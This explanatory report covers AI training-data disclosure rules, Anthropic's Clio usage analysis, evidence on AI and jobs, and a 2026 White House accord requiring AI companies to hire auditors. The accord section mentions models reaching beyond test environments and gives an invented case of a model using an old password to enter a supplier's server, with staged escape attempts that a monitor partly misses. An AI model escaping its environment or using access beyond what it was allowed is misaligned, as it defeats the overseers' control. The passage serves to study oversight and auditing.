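| Other private datasets | Names that are already public; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Websites it crawled | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, types of site, and the largest domains | All other domains, and individual pages |
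| Its own users' data | Whether it used them, and from which services | The data themselves |
| AI-generated data | Names of the models that produced them, if they are on the market | Details of how it used the output |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind that the developer used. In the third part of the form, the developer explains how it respected opt-outs from text and data mining, which EU copyright law otherwise allows, and how it removed illegal content. The developer does not have to disclose the exact mixture of sources or name individual works.

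The rule on domains matters most to website owners. A developer has to list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. A small or medium-sized company may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the rule's scope soon after the template came out.

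Even a complete list would leave large gaps. The owner of a small website would probably not find their site on it. The Commission recommends that developers tell such owners on request whether they used the site, but this is voluntary. The listing rule also covers only crawling by the developer or on its behalf. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that used it names the archive but not the websites in it. The mandatory summary also doesn't cover pages that a chatbot looks up while answering a question.

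The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers of models that were on the market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly but will not check whether a particular work was in the data.

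### What developers have published so far

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for every summary published so far and found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, also complained that big developers had not published summaries.

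The researchers graded the five documents with 242 checks, such as whether the developer had named its crawlers. They gave each document zero, half a point or a full point on each check, and weighted the checks by importance. They scored transparency, which covers how clear and complete the information is, separately from usefulness, which covers whether people can find and act on it. The document for Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Its only answer to a question about whether the company had trained the model on public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers were not sure that Microsoft had meant the document as an official summary.

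By early August 2026 the number of public summaries had risen to 39, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work. The lab's main finding was that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version, so website owners could not check whether it contained their sites. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters against illegal content. Google published one summary for a whole family of models. No summary mentioned any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits.

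The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with 46 models still missing one. A selection of its grades:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
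| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI has a grade above C+ in either column. The best grades went mostly to small or publicly supported projects, which shows that the form is not too burdensome to fill in. Those projects also risk less by doing so, since many of them release their data anyway.

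A low grade does not prove that a company broke the law, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and treated optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who go further. The grades also measure how well a developer filled in the form, which may differ from how much an outsider learns. Bria, an image company, earned high marks partly because it trains only on licensed data, and the form has few questions about such data. Nobody outside the companies can check the answers against the data. The missing domain lists are harder to excuse because the form explicitly calls for them.

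The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies, including developers that had published no summary, had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine. The prospect of enforcement probably helps explain why the lab's count of summaries doubled. In early August the lab found only one summary from a Chinese developer, and its count now includes summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. But the lab has also had longer to search, and some of the additions cover old models such as Microsoft's Phi-1.

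### California's law and inspection in lawsuits

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to train any generative AI system released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must name the datasets' sources or owners and state whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed the data. The EU form covers copyright less directly, but the California law has no standard form, doesn't require developers to list domains, and does not itself set a penalty. xAI sued California over the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that it would force the company to give up trade secrets.

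Plaintiffs in American copyright suits can get much more direct access to the data, because courts can order a defendant to hand over evidence. In September 2024 OpenAI and a group of authors agreed on rules for such an inspection. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine the training data in a secure room, on a computer without an internet connection. They could take notes but not copy the data. Casper and colleagues propose a very similar arrangement for auditors, who would work under supervision on a developer's premises.

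| | EU summary | AB 2013 | Inspection in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the information | Everyone | Everyone | The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts |
| Level of detail | Main datasets and largest domains | General description of datasets | The data themselves |
| Can it identify a single work? | No | No | Yes |
| Who enforces it | AI Office, with fines | No dedicated enforcer | The court |

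Lawsuits have revealed facts that no summary contains. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. He held that training on books was fair use, which American copyright law permits, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million works.

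Few rights holders can use this route. A lawsuit costs a great deal, the inspectors generally have to keep what they see confidential, and the defendant runs the computers they use. In November 2024 lawyers for the *New York Times* told a court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from one of the machines set up for the inspection, and that they had lost about a week's work as a result. The lawyers did not think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspaper's side had requested.

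### Trade secrets and the rights holders' reply

Developers say that their choice of data is one of the main ways their models differ from others. Finding a good mixture of data takes many expensive training runs, which a rival who knew the mixture could skip. Naming licensing partners could also weaken a developer's position in its next negotiation. The Commission largely accepted these points, which is why the form leaves out the mixture, the licensors and the filtering methods.

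Rights holders answer that they cannot enforce a right if they cannot find out whether anyone has infringed it. A case before the CJEU, in which the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot, supports them. The non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the Court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Szpunar does presume that the chatbot used the articles when answering questions, which an outsider can observe much more easily.

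Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own version of the form, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission accepted broad ranges instead of exact amounts. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, it says that the major developers do not meet even this weaker standard. Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) reported in March that the European Parliament had also urged new rules to protect creative works from AI training.

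The secrecy argument is convincing for the mixture and the filters, but much less convincing for the names of crawlers and domains. A crawler that identifies itself already leaves its name in the records of every website it visits, and the website's owner needs that name to block it. A rival could learn from a list of domains where a developer had looked, but not what it kept or how much weight it gave each source. Publishing the list would also make lawsuits against the developer easier, which is a strong reason for a company to withhold it but has little to do with protecting an invention.

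A search service could satisfy part of both demands. OLMoTrace can search trillions of tokens in seconds, and Liu and colleagues point out that it works for any model if the operator has the full training data. A developer could let rights holders submit a passage or a domain name and learn whether it occurs in the data, without seeing anything else. Since a developer might leave some data out of the index, an authority would have to test the service, for example with passages it knows the developer used. The search would still miss reworded text and could not show how a work affected the model. But it would show whether a particular article is in the data, which Like Company could not establish and no EU summary shows.

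## Clio: tracking how people use a chatbot and what follows

Chatbot conversations are as closed to outsiders as most training data, because only the company that runs the chatbot holds them all. They could show how people use AI, but for years companies published little about them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) give four reasons in *Clio*: users share personal and business secrets, reading the conversations can distress human reviewers, competitors could learn from the results, and no team could read millions of messages a day. Clio is Anthropic's attempt to avoid these problems. Claude reads the conversations, and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them.

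### From one conversation to a category

Suppose a nurse asks Claude to improve her application to a clinic in her village. Clio would process her conversation as follows:

1. Anthropic draws a random sample. The main study used one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai.
2. The software extracts attributes of each conversation. It counts the turns directly, and Claude describes the topic in a few words, with instructions to leave out private details. The nurse's request might become "help with a job application".
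3. Another model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm then groups the conversations by these numbers.
4. Claude examines samples from each group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
5. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Claude then checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
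6. Clio arranges the remaining groups, often thousands of them, in a hierarchy. "Improve CVs and cover letters" might come under "Writing assistance".

The algorithm in step 3 is called k-means. It looks for the k groups that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i, and μᵢ is the average embedding of its group. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Every conversation is assigned to a group, so an unusual request can end up among others it barely resembles.

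The method is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats in several languages, with topics they knew in advance. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real users change the subject, use slang and make jokes, so Clio is probably less accurate on their conversations.

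To test Clio's privacy protections, the researchers ran it on 5,000 real conversations and measured how much private information remained after each step. They found none in the final output. Their broad definition of private information included anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff, so the name of the nurse's village would have counted.

The privacy test used a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is small for a system that finds thousands of groups in a million conversations. The sample produces far fewer groups, so the test could easily miss a rare leak. Tamkin and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and they concede that several safeguards could fail on the same conversation. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study, examines how someone could extract private information from Clio's output.

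### Uses and abuses

Web and mobile app development was the largest category in the million conversations, at over 10%. Writing, research and education also ranked high. Some smaller groups of users asked the chatbot to interpret a dream or act as game master for a fantasy adventure. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than average to be about elderly care.

Clio also exposed abuse that nobody could have recognised from a single conversation. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the requests broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Staff also found a second network that used identical prompts to produce sexually explicit role-play, and a third set of accounts that resold access to Claude.

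Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful conversations. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The classifiers had wrongly flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of explicit text. The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, so they could not detect mistakes that Claude and the classifiers shared.

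Clio identifies patterns across many conversations. It is not useful for finding a single extremely dangerous one, and its failure to find misuse does not prove that there is none.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Economic Index, which Anthropic has published since February 2025, applies this approach to work. Anthropic matches conversations with tasks in O*NET, a US government database that lists what people in each occupation do. It also has Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) used such questions to measure how complex each task was, how much autonomy Claude had and whether it succeeded.

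The occupation matched to a request may not be the user's own. A request to fix a program counts as a software developer's task even if it comes from a student. Managers made up 23% of respondents to a survey for the June 2026 index, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

The index classes conversations as automation, where the user hands over a task such as a translation with little further input, or augmentation, where the user works on the task with Claude or learns from it. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. Augmentation on Claude.ai rose from 52% in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Over the same three months, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations, The Decoder reported, so people were using Claude for a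 wider range of work.

Work has been moving to other products, so the stable split on Claude.ai does not mean that automation has stalled. In the June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat products with Claude Code, an agent that works through long tasks by itself. A typical chat conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while the typical Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and about two thirds of the overall difference in autonomy came from people delegating more of the same tasks. Anyone who follows only the chat figures will therefore underestimate how much work people hand over.

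### How ChatGPT differs

OpenAI's researchers and academic economists published a comparable study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues), in September 2025. They also used AI to classify messages so that nobody had to read them. The results look very different:

| | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February to June 2026 | Mid-2025 |
| Coding | 35% of conversations | About 4% of messages |
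| Use outside work | About 35% on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends | 73% of messages |
| Most common | Explanations, documents and reports, guidance | Practical guidance, information, writing |

Part of the gap comes from definitions. OpenAI put everything outside paid work in one category, whereas Anthropic counts coursework separately. The two companies also counted different units in different years. But definitions can hardly explain a ninefold difference in coding, so the two products probably attract different users. Someone who knew only Anthropic's figures would greatly overestimate how much of chatbot use comes from programmers.

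### From use to consequences: the missing jobs

Usage data cover only the conversations themselves. If a customer service department starts drafting its replies with Claude, the index records more drafting, but not whether the department then answers more customers or hires fewer people. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Anthropic has tried to fill the gap with a survey, linking the answers of about 9,700 respondents to their usage data. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. More than a third thought the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs was above 60%. People who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects. These are expectations, and the respondents are unusual. About 30% work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% are women.

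Employment statistics come closer to measuring the consequences. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by two American organisations, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place", rather than losing their jobs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but had hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

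The figure of 1.5 million depends heavily on the trend line. The whole gap would disappear if white-collar employment had been due to grow about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI. The report also finds, without relying on the trend, that white-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But the researchers name two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. RAISE US also has ties to the industry, with Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its partners (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

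### The comparison that attribution needs

To attribute missing jobs to AI, economists have to estimate how many there would have been without it. A common method compares workers whose tasks AI can do with workers whose tasks it can't, before and after AI spread:

effect = change for exposed workers − change for less exposed workers

Suppose a company's young employees change in number like this:

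| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (exposed) | 1,000 | 860 | −14% |
| Building maintenance (less exposed) | 1,000 | 960 | −4% |

The estimated effect is −10 percentage points, because the company's general troubles presumably account for the 4% that both groups lost. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. If high interest rates had hurt customer service more than maintenance, the estimate would include some damage that AI didn't cause.

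Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, made such a comparison with records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll provider. After allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers was stable. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work. It remained when the researchers left out technology firms, which makes the end of the technology hiring boom a less likely explanation.

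Darling (2026) points out in *The Tinder-ization of the job market* that the result is relative. Exposed employers might have cut 8% of these jobs while others added 8%, with no loss overall, so the result can't be converted into a share of the 1.5 million. Darling also cites an analyst who found that the timing of the decline in graduate employment does not match the timing of AI's spread.

Edlich and Slok (2026) made a second comparison in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, using the Economic Index to measure exposure in 321 occupations. They found slower wage growth in the most exposed occupations but no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that employers had adjusted mainly through employment and not pay. Both could be right about employment, since a fall among the youngest workers may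 be too small to detect across a whole occupation, but the disagreement over pay is harder to resolve.

Reports from inside companies also point to slower hiring. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as its use of agents grew. These companies are unusually keen on AI, and neither report shows what hiring would have been without it.

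With records of which firms adopted AI and when, economists could compare the same occupation and age group at early and late adopters. But a firm that already plans to shrink may adopt AI sooner, so the most reliable evidence would come from employers that introduce it first in randomly chosen departments. On current evidence, AI has probably kept some young people from getting a first job in occupations exposed to it, but nobody has shown how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs are due to AI.

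### Why large-scale effects are hard to monitor

Jobs are easy to measure in one respect, because governments already count them. For large-scale impacts in general, Rao and colleagues list defining measures of benefit to people among the main challenges. In this category, they mainly ask whether a system promotes "human flourishing", which has no agreed unit. If a company replaced dull jobs with fewer but better ones, honest analysts might disagree on whether people had gained. The NIST workshops also identified a lack of shared information about data, models and incidents, which leaves outsiders with little to measure.

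One response is to examine a single project in depth. Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters!*, propose the Impact-AI method, an audit that outsiders carry out through interviews once a system is in use. They designed it mainly for projects that claim to do good, such as AI that monitors peatlands, which store carbon. The auditors record who governs the project, how its activities are supposed to produce the benefit, what model and data it uses, and what social, environmental and economic effects it has. They then rate it against a catalogue of criteria, five of which come from research on the public interest:

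| Criterion | A question for the peatland project |
|---|---|
| Public justification | Why is AI better here than an ordinary survey? |
| Equity | Do small landowners benefit as well as large ones? |
| Participation | Could local people influence the design? |
| Technical safeguards | How accurate is the model, and are the data secure? |
| Openness to validation | Can outsiders check the claimed benefit? |

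The result is a short overview that the public can debate, not a label or a check of legal compliance. The method requires the people running a project to state its purpose, which a usage count does not. But the auditors depend on what people tell them, and interviews cannot show what would have happened to the peatland without the project. The method also suits a project with one purpose better than a chatbot with thousands of uses.

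### The company chooses what to publish

Critics of usage research object that the company holds the data, picks the questions and decides which answers to release. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis, and Anthropic has changed its sampling and categories between reports, which makes trends hard to follow.

In its defence, Anthropic has published unflattering results, including the reduced hiring among its customers. It offers a public data explorer, and outsiders can use the index for their own research, as Edlich and Slok did in their paper. Anthropic's *Economics* page says that the company also funds outside research. This is better than publishing nothing, but outsiders still work with the measures that Anthropic chose and cannot tell which results it left out.

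Researchers could gain more independence in several ways. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Legislators could extend that right to chatbots. Researchers can also collect conversations themselves. To build the WildChat dataset, researchers gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. Volunteers may not be typical, though, and Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contained an unusual number of requests for image prompts. Public statistics don't depend on the companies at all. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) maps the US federal data relevant to AI and work.

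### Is this surveillance?

People tell chatbots about illnesses, money and marriages, and many would be uneasy to learn that software sorts these conversations for research. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio could seem invasive and damage users' trust. They reply that analysts see only large groups, that the techniques were already common in other industries, and that publishing the method lets others criticise it.

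The reply is reasonable for the research runs but much weaker for the safety runs. When Anthropic looks for abuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can trace results to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff may then read conversations. Anthropic does not ban anyone based on Clio's groups alone, and it could hardly have stopped the spam network without identifying the accounts. Still, this is surveillance, and users have to trust the company to limit it.

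Anthropic has also loosened its limits on this kind of analysis. In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Clio did not support analysis by geography, and listed this as a safeguard. The Economic Index now covers countries and every US state, and the 2026 survey linked people's answers to as many as 20 of their sessions. Anthropic describes its methods as privacy-preserving, and each change may be harmless, but none needed approval from an outside body.

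Giving researchers the raw conversations would reduce the company's power, but also users' privacy. In a safer arrangement, outsiders would choose the questions, and the company would run them through a system like Clio and return only results for large groups. An independent body would have to approve the questions and check that the company had released every answer.

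## The White House accord: outside auditors for AI companies

Independent checking is also the main promise of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Donald Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the signatories as Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

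### The four commitments and their dates

The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which calls for "four layers of controls and audits". It set no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

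| Layer | What the company promises | Date | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats; keep them from hacking | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What the standards must contain |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 | The team's size and powers |
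| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have it assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish, and whether anyone publishes the result |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that staff fix any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What the committee must do if they don't |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the roadmap requires the companies to publish a process for keeping models out of systems they should not enter, and draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity, by the end of December.

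*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company that misses a date faces no penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Zuckerberg said the aim was to give the public confidence in the technology. He called the accord "a start", according to *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (The Hitavada, 2026).

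The dates are still an improvement, because a journalist can ask each company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor. But it is odd that the companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will presumably apply.

### What the accord covers

The accord covers only part of what people want to know about AI systems. It addresses how a system reaches decisions by requiring companies to monitor their models' conduct, which could lead an auditor to look for hidden goals. It does not provide for an explanation to a person whom a system has refused a loan or a phone contract.

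The accord does not mention training data, although an auditor may need them to explain conduct like that of Mythos 5.

The accord's list of effects on society concentrates on sudden and severe ones, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It leaves out slow or widely spread effects, such as fewer jobs for young people or biased hiring. The accord also binds only the companies that develop the models, not the hospitals, banks or cities that use them.

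### One finding on its way to the board

An invented case shows how a problem could pass through the four layers, and where it could stop. While a company is testing a new model before release, the model finds an old password and uses it to enter a supplier's server.

1. **Internal controls.** A monitoring program should have stopped the model, but it only logged the event. The engineer on duty puts the event down to a configuration error. The finding could end here, because the accord does not define which events staff must report to anyone else.
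2. **Internal team.** Two weeks later the team reads the log and has the password cancelled. It records the problem as fixed, although the monitoring program is as weak as before.
3. **Outside auditor.** The auditor stages 50 escape attempts, and the program misses 12 of them, or 24%. The company objects that eight of the missed attempts were unrealistic. Without those eight, the program missed four of 42, or about 10%.
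4. **Board committee.** The committee reads the auditor's report and asks for a better program by the spring. The accord does not require the company to delay the model's release, or to tell the supplier, the government or the public.

The company could also have kept the auditor away from the problem by hiring it to examine only the safeguards against biological weapons. Its report could be accurate and favourable, and customers might take it as approval of the whole model.

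The dispute in the third step may be honest, since auditors sometimes stage unrealistic tests. But the company has no reason to complain about unrealistic attempts that its program caught, so the 10% figure is probably too low. The auditor should publish both figures and the reason for the difference, or at least give both to the board.

A deeper problem is that the company sets the standard, since under the accord the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". If the company's standard were catching 70% of escape attempts, this program would pass, because it caught 38 of 50, or 76%. A good auditor would add that missing about one attempt in four is dangerous, but the accord does not require an opinion on whether the standard is high enough.

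### How independent the auditor has to be

The accord requires an "independent" auditor or evaluator but does not define "independent". The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. The accord does not specify who may dismiss the auditor, or which models, records and staff the auditor may have access to. The report goes to the board committee, and nobody else has a right to read it.

Avani Desai's main criticism, in *Schellman CEO* (2026), is that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, leaving customers and regulators unsure how far to rely on either. A firm could even audit controls it had helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from stricter rules about who may carry them out.

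She wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to an independent review of their work. Their reports should make clear what they examined and what they left out. If a developer disputes a finding, the auditor must be free to stand by it.

Anyone can confirm Desai's main point by reading the accord, so her commercial interest does not weaken it. But that interest is a reason to be more cautious about accreditation, the part of her proposal that her firm already sells. Accreditation can confirm that an auditor follows sound procedures, but a firm with sound procedures may still lack the skill to find a hidden goal in a language model. Desai writes that auditing experience and technical knowledge are both necessary, and that neither is enough for every part of an AI system. Without some rules for auditors, the accord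 could lead to the audit-washing that critics found under New York's hiring law.

Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed a stricter definition of independence in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The accord contains none of their conditions. Under these, an AI company may not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the evaluator's findings. The evaluator keeps full control over what it writes and discloses its methods, findings and access. Each company should also host several evaluators and let them make their disagreements known.

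Anthropic, a signatory, has done more than it promised. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the non-profit that is also reviewing Anthropic's incidents, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also accepts that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine.

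Another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, fits the researchers' conditions less well. Accenture and Anthropic announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025, in which Accenture helps other businesses adopt Claude. Accenture may keep its evaluators apart from its consultants, but the letter's rule against other significant business would probably still exclude it.

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The evaluator gets deeper access than most outside auditors, but the company can choose another evaluator or end the arrangement, so an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a motive to be lenient.

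### What changed in financial auditing in 2002

Auditors of company accounts had the same problem. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen therefore risked losing a valuable consulting client if it objected to the accounts. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years.

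The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which took control over the auditor away from managers, restricted what else the auditor could sell to the same client, and set up a public board to inspect auditors' work. The Act also requires the lead partner on an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years.

| | Listed companies before 2002 | Listed companies after 2002 | AI companies under the accord |
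|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires and dismisses the auditor | In practice, often the managers | A committee of independent directors | Not specified |
| Other work for the same client | Mostly allowed | Many kinds banned, including bookkeeping and designing financial systems | Not specified |
| Who checks the auditor | Mainly other accounting firms | A public oversight board that can impose fines | Nobody |
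| Who sets the standard | The accounting profession, under government supervision | Accounting and auditing bodies, under government supervision | The company |
| Who can read the auditor's opinion | Everyone | Everyone | The board committee |

The accord's fourth layer resembles the committee of independent directors in the 2002 law, but it lacks that committee's main power, choosing the auditor. The directors' independence may also be limited. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so nobody can join or stay on its board against his wishes.

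On publication, the accord demands less than American law demanded of Enron, whose investors could at least read the auditor's opinion.

The reforms of 2002 did not end weak audits, and the client still pays the auditor. In 2023 the oversight board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in nearly half of the audits inspected, although the inspectors deliberately pick riskier ones. The findings also support having the board, because without its inspections nobody would know how many of these audits were weak.

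The comparison with accounting is limited because accountants have long-established rules for what counts as a profit or a debt, while AI auditors have no such rules for deciding whether a model is safe. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of the same gap in monitoring. Congress could copy the rules on independence quickly, but developing better ways to measure safety will take research.

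### Levels of assurance and compulsory testing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can see how much to trust an audit. An auditor at the lowest level examines particular systems for a limited time. An auditor at the highest level continuously verifies the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive it.

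In the invented case, an auditor working at a low level might have to take the company's word that the log of escape attempts was complete. At the top level, the auditor would need its own way to detect missing entries. The accord sets no level, so either a brief review or a year of close inspection would fulfil it. If a company had to state the level of its audit, it could no longer present a brief review as a close inspection.

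The higher levels may be hard to reach soon. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than methods for evaluating them. Frequent retesting would help with part of this problem. Desai describes a new service from an American accountants' association and the company AIUC that combines a standard check of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

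In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, tests by outsiders and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under such a law, the board committee in the invented case could no longer settle the matter privately. The law could still let the company choose its evaluator, which is the weakness Congress addressed in 2002.

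### Secrecy, cost and "regulatory capture"

Companies have good reasons to keep part of an audit secret. Anthropic argues that some of the information would help attackers and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These reasons justify withholding how a model escaped, but hardly the fact that a safeguard failed. Financial auditors publish an opinion without publishing the client's books, and METR's promise to publish its results suggests that AI evaluators can do something similar.

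Audit costs matter little to the six signatories but much more to their smaller competitors. Desai warns that if audits become too expensive for small firms, part of the market will go unchecked. She would match the requirements to the risk, as California's SB 53 does by applying only to developers of the most advanced models.

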